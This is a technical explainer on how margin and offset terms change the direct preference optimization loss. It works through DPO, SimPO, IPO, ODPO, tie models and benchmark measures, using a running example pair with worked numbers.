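# Margin and offset terms in direct preference optimization

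## The gap that direct preference optimization trains

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model, after its initial training, towards responses that people prefer. It trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a response y_w that a judge preferred (the winner) and a response y_l to the same prompt that the judge liked less (the loser). Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. That earlier method first trains a separate reward model to predict the judges' preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO skips both stages and trains the language model on the pairs with an ordinary loss function.

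For each pair, the loss depends only on the gap between how far the model has moved towards the winner and how far it has moved towards the loser. The loss falls as this gap grows, and it sets no level that the gap has to reach. Several later methods add one. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) subtracts the same fixed amount from every pair's gap. Identity preference optimization (IPO) pulls the gap towards one fixed value, whether the gap is above or below it. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (ODPO; Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts an amount that depends on each pair's quality scores. Whether these changes help depends a good deal on what the plain loss already does with the gap.

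### From comparisons to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired contests from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings. It assigns every response a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Applied to the difference between two scores, it gives 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the difference is 1 and about 95% when the difference is 3.

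The second ingredient is the goal that DPO shares with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The trained model π_θ should produce responses with high scores without straying too far from the reference model π_ref, the frozen model from which training starts:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. Without the penalty, a model can learn to produce strange text that still scores well.

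This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by an exponential of the score:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

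The normalizing term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Direct preference optimization then replaces π* with the model being trained and chooses its parameters to make the recorded judgments as likely as possible.

The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of a response, a score read off the model's own probabilities. The winner's implicit reward minus the loser's is the implicit reward gap, u. The same gap without the factor β is h, so that u = βh, and the DPO loss for one pair is

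loss = −log σ(u)

Later sections use the same example pair to compare losses. Let β = 0.1. Suppose that partway through training the winner's log-ratio to the reference, log(π_θ/π_ref), is +2, so the model gives that response about 7.4 times its initial probability. The loser's log-ratio is −3, so its probability has fallen to about a twentieth of its initial value. Then h = 2 − (−3) = 5 and u = 0.5. The model's implied probability that the winner is preferred is σ(0.5) = 0.622, and the loss is 0.474. At the start of training, when the model and its reference were identical, the gap was 0 and the loss was 0.693.

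### The gradient and the role of β

Training changes the model along the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

−β · σ(−u) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The bracket sets the direction of the update, so a step against the gradient raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The factor σ(−u) is the gradient weight, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's effect on the update. For the example pair it is 0.378. Every pair starts with a weight of exactly one half (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026), and the weight shrinks continuously as the gap widens.

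| u | h at β = 0.1 | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order and little weight to pairs it already separates well. The weight never reaches zero at any finite gap, though at u = 4 it is only about a twentieth of the example pair's weight.

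In the original objective, β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from its reference. In the loss, it converts changes in log-probability into units of u. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts. At β = 0.5, the example pair's h of 5 would give u = 2.5 and a weight of only 0.076. The whole multiplier in the gradient is β · σ(−βh), so it starts five times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1 but shrinks faster as h grows. The two multipliers are almost equal at h = 5, at about 0.038, and beyond that point the larger β gives the smaller multiplier. This is how a high β keeps the model near its reference. Because β scales h, a required gap of 1 in u takes an h of 10 at β = 0.1 but only 2 at β = 0.5.

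### Which response won, and nothing else

The DPO loss does not account for how much better the winner was than the loser. Suppose one user wants a summary of a news article, and both summaries are accurate, but one reads slightly more smoothly. Another user asks which cleaning products are safe to mix, and one response warns against combining bleach and ammonia while the other recommends it. A judge might score the summaries 8 and 7.5 out of 10, and the cleaning advice 9 and 1. For each pair, DPO receives only a prompt, a winner and a loser. Both pairs start at u = 0 with a weight of 0.5, and if both reach u = 0.5, each has a loss of 0.474 and a weight of 0.378. Amini and colleagues start from this complaint, contrasting pairs in which the winner is only slightly better with pairs in which the loser contains harmful or toxic content.

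The Bradley-Terry model can represent a kind of preference strength through how often judges choose one response over another. Suppose 1,000 judges compared the same two responses and 622 of them chose y_w. The average loss over those records would be lowest at a gap of u = 0.5, and a more lopsided vote for y_w would raise the best gap. With one-sided labels, where each pair got a single judgment, this information is missing, and every recorded preference looks unanimous. Frequency also doesn't quite measure how much better a response is, since nearly everyone will prefer the copy of a paragraph without a typo, even though the typo matters very little.

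The rest of the dataset probably restores some of the lost information. All pairs update the same model parameters, so if dangerous advice loses every time it appears, many pairs push the model in the same direction, while the updates from near-ties like the summary example partly cancel out. It is hard to tell from the loss alone how far this makes up for the missing grades.

Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer one response over another. Amini and colleagues point to Touvron and colleagues, who in 2023 had annotators choose among four levels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) represents each annotation as a direction (which response won) and a strength on an ordered scale. Plain DPO uses only the direction.

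### Where required gaps came from

The idea of requiring a lead, not just a correct ordering, comes from margin classifiers, which are much older than DPO. These classifiers are trained to separate two classes by a clear distance because a wider separation tends to generalize better to new data. Meng and colleagues cite this work as a reason for their fixed term, and note that such a term is called "home advantage" in Bradley-Terry models.

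Margins that grow with the severity of an error predate DPO. *Softmax-Margin CRFs* (Gimpel and Smith, 2010) addresses the labelling of names of people, places and organizations in text, where some wrong labellings are worse than others. It builds on max-margin training from 2003, which requires the correct output to outscore each wrong one by a margin that grows with the error's cost, a measure of how bad the error is. Softmax-margin extends this to probabilistic models by adding the cost to the wrong output's score inside the exponential. With only two candidate outputs, the loss reduces to −log σ(s_w − s_l − cost), where s_w and s_l are the scores of the correct and wrong outputs. This is the DPO loss with a pair-specific amount subtracted from the gap. In the paper's experiment, softmax-margin reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 85.84, against 85.46 for ordinary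 likelihood training. The gain was small but statistically significant.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month as DPO, used a fixed gap to train language models on preferences. Its loss is max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x)), plus a term that keeps the model close to its earlier training. The constant δ is 1.0 for every pair. Once the winner's log-probability leads by δ, this part of the loss and its gradient are zero for that pair, which never happens in DPO. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO applies a logistic curve to the gap u, while IPO applies a square and a normalized SLiC-HF applies a hinge to the same gap.

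Papers use the word "margin" for different things. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* uses it for u. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) uses it for the rating difference that decides whether a pair enters the training set. From here on, "margin" means an amount that the loss subtracts from u.

### The data and the measures

Many experiments on these losses draw on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 instructions. Four models from a pool of 17 responded to each instruction, and GPT-4 scored the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, as *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes. The dataset also contains written critiques, according to its own paper, *UltraFeedback* (2023). To train with DPO, researchers use the scores to label responses as winners and losers. Some use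 only the prompts. In one setup, Meng and colleagues had the model under training write five new responses per prompt, and a separate scoring model picked the best and the worst.

The usual measure of a trained model is its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed opponent's. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. For each prompt, the judge gives a probability that the trained model's response is the better one, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

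Judges of this kind are biased toward long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured this bias by changing only the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the response, how much longer it was than the opponent's, and how hard the instruction was. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would have done with answers of equal length. This correction changed the win rates to 41.9% for the concise prompt and 51.6% for the detailed one. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models,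 from 0.94 to 0.98. The length-controlled win rate is still used, and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* reports it against the newer GPT-4o.

Arena-Hard is a harder test, with 500 prompts, many of them technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected them from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. Each model's answers are compared with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the first position. Meng and colleagues report Arena-Hard win rates without length correction. Small differences on either benchmark deserve some caution. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models of the time and found that confidence intervals overlapped for about 17% of model pairs on length-controlled AlpacaEval and about 13% on Arena-Hard.

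Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the winner has the higher implicit reward (u above 0), so measuring it requires no judge of new responses. The example pair counts as correct, but the model can still be more likely to generate the loser. Suppose the reference model gave the winner a log-probability of −60 and the loser −50. After the changes of +2 and −3, these become −58 and −53, and the loser is still about 150 times as likely as the winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often models give the winner the higher likelihood, and found that most leading preference-trained models did so on fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. It attributes this to the DPO objective, which has trouble correcting even mild ranking errors that the reference model already makes.

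## What a margin changes in the loss

With a margin m, the loss for one pair becomes

loss = −log σ(u − m) = log(1 + e^(m − u))

and its gradient weight becomes σ(m − u). The direction of the update and the factor β in front of it stay the same. For the example pair, with u = 0.5, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.474 to 0.974 and the weight from 0.378 to 0.622. Both curves simply move to the right by m, so a pair with a gap of 1.5 and a margin of 1 has the same loss and weight as a pair with a gap of 0.5 and no margin.

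### A heavier push without a stopping point

A positive margin raises the weight of every pair, by a factor of (1 + e^u)/(1 + e^(u − m)), which grows with u. At m = 1, the weight of a wrongly ranked pair at u = −1 rises by about 20%, that of a pair at u = 0 by 46%, and that of a pair at u = 4 by about 160%. A fixed margin therefore makes training less concentrated on the hard pairs. A pair at u = −1 has six times the weight of a pair at u = 2 in plain DPO, but only a little over three times the weight with m = 1.

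A large enough margin gives all pairs almost the same weight. When m is much larger than u, the loss is very nearly m − u, which is linear in u. At m = 10, every pair with a gap between −1 and 4 has a weight above 0.997. Training then just increases the average gap over the dataset, and a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap counts about as much as one it still ranks wrongly.

Training continues on a pair after its gap u reaches m. The weight at u = m is exactly one half, the same as every pair has at the start of plain DPO. With one-sided labels, the loss keeps falling as u grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that, without a margin, the best gap equals the log-odds of the true preference, which are infinite when the preference is certain. Adding a margin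 shifts the loss curve by m, so an infinite best gap remains infinite.

The margin delays the point at which a pair's weight in the gradient becomes small. The weight falls to 0.018 at u = 4 in plain DPO and at u = 5 with m = 1. At β = 0.1, that extra unit of u requires the winner's probability to grow by another factor of about 22,000 relative to the loser's.

### Three shapes past the required gap

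Other losses do have a stopping point. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places the losses of DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF in one family of convex functions f of the gap u. The only other condition is that f slopes downwards at u = 0, so that the first step widens the gap in the right direction. With a required gap of 1, the squared loss is (u − 1)² and the hinge is max(0, 1 − u).

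The table shows how strongly each loss pushes towards a wider gap, measured as the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. A negative number means the loss narrows the gap.

| u | Hinge, required gap 1 | Logistic, no margin | Logistic, m = 1 | Squared, target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.269 | −2 |
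| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.047 | −6 |

The hinge loss has a constant gradient with respect to the gap until the gap reaches the required size, then a gradient of zero. The logistic loss's gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, with or without a margin. The squared loss's gradient grows with the gap's distance from its target, and it reverses direction if the gap overshoots. Tang and colleagues conclude that, at the same β, the hinge and squared losses keep the model closer to its reference than the logistic loss does. In their toy problem, which has three possible responses and a fixed ranking, the logistic loss keeps moving probability to the best response whatever β is, while the other two losses limit this shift.

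This version of SLiC-HF simplifies the original, whose hinge requires a lead of 1 in the model's own log-probabilities, with no reference model or β. The example pair's winner trails by 5 in log-probability, so the original hinge term is 6 and the pair contributes a full-strength gradient. That gradient would become zero only when the winner was e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the loser. In the simplified version, the same pair has u = 0.5, which is already half the required gap.

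The shapes of the losses matter less early in training. Tang and colleagues approximate each loss around u = 0 by a term that rewards a wider gap and a term that penalizes its square. The relative strength of the penalty is β · |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is β for the squared loss and β/2 for plain DPO. They do not treat a logistic loss with a margin, but the same calculation gives β · σ(−m), or 0.269β at m = 1. While gaps are small, adding a margin of 1 to DPO at β = 0.1 therefore weakens the regularization toward the reference model about as much as lowering β to 0.054. An experiment that adds a margin without changing β may partly measure the effect of a lower β.

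Some evidence suggests that tuning β matters more than the shape of the loss. Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with six losses over a wide range of β and judged the outputs with a separate 11-billion-parameter model. The best win rates were similar across losses and came at similar distances from the reference model. The best β was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. This parity may not hold in every setup. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) found that the squared loss beat the logistic loss on a summarization benchmark, which they attribute to its stronger curvature.

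### When judges disagree

So far the same response has always won. Suppose instead that judges prefer response A to response B with probability p, and let u be A's implicit reward minus B's, whichever of them wins a particular judgment. With a fixed margin γ, the expected loss is

−p · log σ(u − γ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−u − γ)

Both terms contain the same γ, because the recorded winner has to lead by γ whether it is A or B. The loss is lowest where the two pushes balance:

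p · σ(γ − u) = (1 − p) · σ(γ + u)

This is a quadratic equation in e^u, with the solution

e^u = [(2p − 1) + √((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)e^(−2γ))] / [2(1 − p)e^(−γ)]

When γ = 0, the solution reduces to u = logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference. Agarwal and colleagues give this optimum for the logistic loss and u = 2p − 1 for the squared loss. The hinge loss has its minimum at u = 1 whenever 1/2 < p < 1.

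| Share preferring A (p) | Plain DPO | Fixed margin, γ = 1 | Squared, target 1 | Hinge, required gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | anywhere from −1 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 5.59 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 | 1 or more |

A fixed margin γ widens the reward gap that minimizes the loss, without changing which response has the higher reward. When preferences are almost evenly split, the margin multiplies this gap by (1 + e^γ)/2, which is 1.86 for γ = 1. When preferences are nearly unanimous, it adds γ to the gap. The gap stays at 0 when preferences are exactly evenly split.

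Because of this stretching, σ(u) no longer estimates how often judges prefer A. At γ = 1, a 60% preference produces the gap that plain DPO would assign to a 68% preference, and a 90% preference produces the gap for 96%. Larger margins exaggerate small majorities much more. At γ = 5, the best gap for a 60% preference is 4.31, which plain DPO would assign to a preference of nearly 99%.

These gaps correspond to very large changes in the model's probabilities. In plain DPO, the best model multiplies the reference's ratio between the two responses by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). For p = 0.9 and β = 0.1, that is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Adding a fixed margin of 1 multiplies this factor by roughly another 8,000.

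### Offsets that come from scores

An offset can change sign when the other response wins, and this makes it a different kind of term. Give each response a score s and let Δ = s(A) − s(B). When A wins, the loss subtracts Δ from A's gap. When B wins, it subtracts s(B) − s(A), which is −Δ, from B's gap. The expected loss is then

−p · log σ(u − Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−(u − Δ))

This is the plain DPO loss with u − Δ in place of u, so the best gap is logit(p) + Δ. With Δ = 1, the best gap is 1.41 for p = 0.6 and 3.20 for p = 0.9. If the judges split evenly, it is 1, whereas a fixed margin would leave it at 0. If 60% of the judges prefer A but B scores one point higher, the best gap is −0.59, which favors B despite the majority preference for A.

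The same offset can go into the reference model instead. Since u already contains −β log π_ref for the winner and +β log π_ref for the loser, subtracting the score difference has the same effect as training plain DPO against the tilted reference

μ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(s(x, y)/β)

Agarwal and colleagues list a base policy of this kind for each method they cover, and note that ODPO fits their framework when the offset is a plain difference in scores. The trained model still starts from π_ref, so on every pair whose winner has the higher score, its initial ratio of winner to loser probability is lower than the tilted reference's. The scale of the scores matters a great deal because, at β = 0.1, one extra point multiplies a response's reference probability by about 22,000 before normalization.

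With the tilted reference, the best model is proportional to π_ref · exp((r + s)/β), where r is the reward that explains the judges' choices and s is the score. If the judges already choose according to the score, so that logit(p) = Δ, the best gap is 2Δ and the score counts twice. Halving β in plain DPO would lead to the same model. An offset can add information when the scores differ from the judges' choices, or when one-sided labels don't show how strong the preference was.

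Offsets can also be negative. R-DPO, a variant of DPO that discourages long answers, in effect gives each response a score of −α times its length. If α is 0.01 and the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the offset is −1, and the example pair's weight drops from 0.378 to 0.182.

An offset is equivalent to a tilted reference only if it can be written as s(A) − s(B), where s assigns a number to each response. Wills and colleagues show that a function of two responses has this form exactly when it sums to zero around every triangle of responses. A fixed positive margin γ does not have this form. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the first two margins would have to add up to the third, but all three are γ. Split votes on a single pair also rule this form out, because s(A) − s(B) and s(B) − s(A) cannot both equal γ.

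Some offsets fail as well, stretching the gap on a given pair in the same way as a fixed margin. Amini and colleagues allow any increasing function of the score difference, including the logarithm. For scores of 3, 2 and 1, the logarithm gives offsets of 0 for each neighbouring pair and 0.69 for the outer pair, so the neighbouring offsets don't add up to the outer one. Grades such as "significantly better" have the same problem when judges disagree, because whichever response wins gets a positive margin.

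Most preference datasets contain too few comparisons per prompt to show the distinction. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports that 22,112 of the 22,756 training prompts in HelpSteer3, a dataset of graded human preferences, had only one distinct pair of responses. Excluding one record that compared a response with itself, the margins could not be written as score differences for only 12 prompts. When a pair appears once, with one winner, it is always possible to choose scores afterwards that reproduce its margin. If the scores determine the winner, the label never flips, so the loss again has no finite minimum.

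### Ties and home advantage

Plain DPO assigns A and B win probabilities of σ(u) and σ(−u), which sum to 1. With a fixed margin γ > 0, they become σ(u − γ) and σ(−u − γ), which sum to less than 1. For u = 0.5 and γ = 1, they are 0.378 and 0.182, so the total falls short of 1 by 0.440.

A model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 identifies the remainder as the probability of a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, bring it into DPO. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge cannot perceive very small differences in quality and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold. If that threshold is γ, the probability that A wins is σ(u − γ), and the tie probability is the right-hand side of

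1 − σ(u − γ) − σ(−u − γ) = (e^(2γ) − 1) · σ(u − γ) · σ(−u − γ)

Writing out the logistic functions confirms that the two sides are equal. For the numbers above, the right-hand side is 6.389 × 0.378 × 0.182, or 0.440.

Amini and colleagues derive the same win probability differently, by adding random noise to each implicit reward. They show that σ(u − Δ) is the probability that the noisy gap exceeds the offset Δ. With a fixed positive threshold γ, neither response wins if the noisy gap is between −γ and γ. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* makes this point about its own margin losses and cautions that such probabilities are not the probabilities of the recorded labels.

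DPO with a fixed margin is therefore the Rao-Kupper model trained only on wins, as Chen and colleagues observe. The margin widens reward gaps because the model assigns some probability to ties but the dataset has none, so training lowers that probability by increasing the gaps.

But the missing ties are often a result of how developers prepare the data. Chen and colleagues point to Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO training. To model data with the ties removed, one would divide the probability that A wins by the probability that either response wins:

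σ(u − γ) / [σ(u − γ) + σ(−u − γ)]

Suppose γ = 1 and A wins 90% of the judgments that remain. The best gap is 1.57 under this corrected likelihood, 2.20 under plain DPO, and 3.10 under the uncorrected fixed margin. Correcting for the discarded ties therefore lowers the gap relative to plain DPO, while adding the fixed margin raises it. The tie model gives no reason to add a fixed margin to data of this kind, so the margin has to be justified by its results.

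Chen and colleagues kept tied pairs in the training data for a translation task. They had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They set the threshold to log 3, or about 1.10, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. They used the fixed-margin loss for clear pairs and a loss that pulls u towards 0 for tied pairs.

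Adding tied pairs to plain DPO made its translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the model matched DPO trained on clear pairs only and stayed closer to the reference. On held-out tied pairs at β = 0.1, plain DPO trained on clear pairs gave an average gap of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations, in either direction. The Rao-Kupper version had an average gap of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. It also distinguished clear pairs from ties more accurately, at 73.1% against 60.1%. Much of the improvement probably comes from the tied pairs, since they are the only part of this loss that pulls gaps back towards zero, so these runs provide little evidence about the effect of a margin on its own.

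*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) also adds tied pairs to DPO training, but selects them by a score instead of sampling them uniformly.

The other name for a fixed margin, "home advantage", fits less well. In a sports model, the home team gets a bonus b, so it wins with probability σ(r_home − r_away + b) and the visitors win with probability σ(r_away − r_home − b). These sum to 1 because the home team is known before the match and keeps the bonus whoever wins. A fixed margin in preference training gives the bonus to the losing response, which is known only after the judge has chosen. A score-based offset is closer to home advantage, since it belongs to a response before any judgment and changes sign when the winner changes.

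### The margin already inside DPO

Plain DPO has a per-pair margin of its own. Separating the trained model's log-probabilities from the reference's gives

u = β · log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)) − β · log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The first term is the model's own log-probability gap, multiplied by β. The second is constant for each pair because the reference model is frozen, and it has the same position in the loss as a margin. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes it as a per-example constant offset. The reference term is a difference between two per-response numbers, so by the additive rule for offsets, the best value of the first term is logit(p) plus the reference term.

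For the example pair, the reference's log-probabilities were −60 for the winner and −50 for the loser. At β = 0.1, this gives a margin of 0.1 × (−60 + 50) = −1. The trained model's log-probabilities of −58 and −53 give a first term of −0.5, and subtracting −1 leaves u = 0.5, as before. Because the margin is negative, the pair counts as correctly ranked even though the loser is still more likely under the trained model. If the reference's log-probability had been higher for the winner by the same amount, the margin would have been +1.

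DPO's built-in margin is thus lowest where the reference model is most wrong and highest where it is already right. The margin requires an improvement on the reference's odds, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it the same way. This fits the goal of staying near the reference, but it leaves many pairs in the same state as the example pair. Meng and colleagues found that among training pairs whose winner had the higher implicit reward under DPO, the winner still had the lower average log-probability per token in almost half.

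SimPO removes the reference term and puts the constant γ in its place. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) shows the parallel by writing SimPO's loss with a stand-in for the reference model. The stand-in would have to favour the winner by the same amount on every pair, which no real language model can do without access to the preference labels. In Agarwal and colleagues' summarization tests, dropping the real reference term made the trained model slightly but consistently worse.

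If a loss keeps the reference term and adds a fixed margin, the two add together. With γ = 1, the example pair has a total margin of 1 − 1 = 0 on the model's own log-probability gap, so the pair meets its margin when the model is equally likely to generate either response. If the reference instead prefers the winner by the same amount, the total is 2, and the winner must be e^20 (nearly 500 million) times as likely as the loser.

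## The fixed margin in SimPO

SimPO has no reference model and therefore no built-in margin, so γ is the only amount its loss subtracts from the gap between the two responses' scores. Meng and colleagues score a response by its average log-probability per token, while DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so a margin of 1 is a very different requirement in the two methods.

### Building the loss

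A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The log-probability of the whole response is the sum over its tokens. No token's log-probability can be above zero, so longer responses tend to have lower sums. With the sum as the reward, a long winner starts at a disadvantage against a short loser, and Meng and colleagues argue that training then inflates the probabilities of long responses to compensate. They divide by the number of tokens, |y|:

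a(y) = log π_θ(y|x) / |y|

Raising e to the power a(y) gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or roughly the response's typical token probability.

The average log-probability is also closer to what guides generation, which uses no reference model and roughly favours responses with a high average. In SimPO, a preferred response with the higher implicit reward always has the higher average too, which is true of only about half of such pairs in DPO. In the SimPO paper's comparison with a standard DPO implementation, dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10%.

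SimPO multiplies the average by β to get the implicit reward, so u = β · [a(y_w) − a(y_l)], and then subtracts γ:

loss = −log σ(β · [a(y_w) − a(y_l)] − γ)

Suppose the example pair's winner has 50 tokens and its loser has 40. The trained model's log-probabilities of −58 and −53 then average −1.16 and −1.325 per token, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.31 and 0.27. The full losing response is still about 150 times as likely as the winning one, but the winner has the higher average. With β = 2.0 and γ = 1.6, u is 0.33, the loss is 1.52 and the gradient weight is σ(1.6 − 0.33) = 0.78. Without γ, the weight would be 0.42.

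The gradient for one pair is

−β · σ(γ − u) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x)/|y_w| − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)/|y_l|]

Because SimPO divides the reward by length, each response's contribution to the update is also divided by its length. Long responses therefore don't get larger updates just for having more tokens, as they can in DPO.

Pairs also start SimPO training with different gaps, which depend on the initial model, whereas in DPO every gap starts at 0. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured these initial gaps on four datasets made for SimPO training. The gaps were spread almost symmetrically around a median of zero, so about half of the winners start with a lower average log-probability than their losers.

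### The required gap is γ/β

The same loss can be written with β outside the bracket:

loss = −log σ(β · [a(y_w) − a(y_l) − γ/β])

To meet the margin, the winner's average log-probability must exceed the loser's by γ/β, so how demanding the margin is depends on both γ and β. Raising β from 2.0 to 2.5 at γ = 1.6 lowers the required gap from 0.8 to 0.64.

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two setups each. In the Base setup, they fine-tuned a pretrained model for chat and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. In the Instruct setup, they started with an existing chat model and trained it on pairs of its own responses. They later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with a stronger scoring model to choose the preferred and rejected responses, and with a much larger β.

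| Setup | β | γ | Required gap γ/β | Ratio of typical token probabilities | Weight when the averages are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, new labels | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.95 |

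The last row has the largest γ but the second-smallest required gap. On Mistral-Base, the required gap is 0.8, so a winner meets the margin when its typical token is about 2.2 times as probable as the loser's, for instance 0.67 against 0.30. On Mistral-Instruct, the gap is 0.12, and the winner's typical token needs to be only 13% more probable. These ratios multiply across tokens. For two responses of 200 tokens, a winner that just meets the margin is about 10^69 times as likely as the loser on Mistral-Base and about 26 billion times as likely on Mistral-Instruct.

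The winning response's typical token probability can't exceed 1, so a gap of 0.8 requires the losing response's to fall below 0.45. In practice, the losing response's has to fall much further, because the winning response's stays well short of 1. A large γ/β can therefore be met only by making losing responses unlikely, whatever happens to the winning ones.

With the required gap held fixed, β sets how sharply the weight falls around it. At β = 2.0 and γ = 1.6, the weight drops from 0.83 at equal averages to 0.50 at the required gap and 0.17 at twice that gap. At β = 10 and γ = 3, the weights at the same three points are 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. Fan and colleagues describe β as a filter because a high β gives more of the update to pairs in the wrong order and almost none to pairs that are already well separated.

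*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varied β while keeping γ/β fixed. SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose as β increased from 1 to 10, for both Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and then levelled off. This is a cleaner test than changing β alone in the original formula, which also changes the required gap. The rerun of Llama-3-Instruct is harder to interpret because it used new labels. SimPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, but DPO's rose by almost as much, from 40.3% to 48.2%, so most of SimPO's gain probably came from the labels.

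### How much of the result comes from γ

Meng and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately by training one version with no margin (γ = 0) and another with the sum of the token log-probabilities in place of their average.

| | Mistral-Base, length-controlled win rate | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, length-controlled win rate | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
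| Full SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| γ = 0 | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| No length normalization | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |

On Mistral-Base, removing γ lowers the score by 4.7 points, against a standard deviation of about 1.2. On Mistral-Instruct, it lowers the score by 1.2 points, less than the standard deviation of about 1.4, and the half-point difference on Arena-Hard is well inside the confidence interval. These standard deviations are about what chance would produce with 805 prompts, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs.

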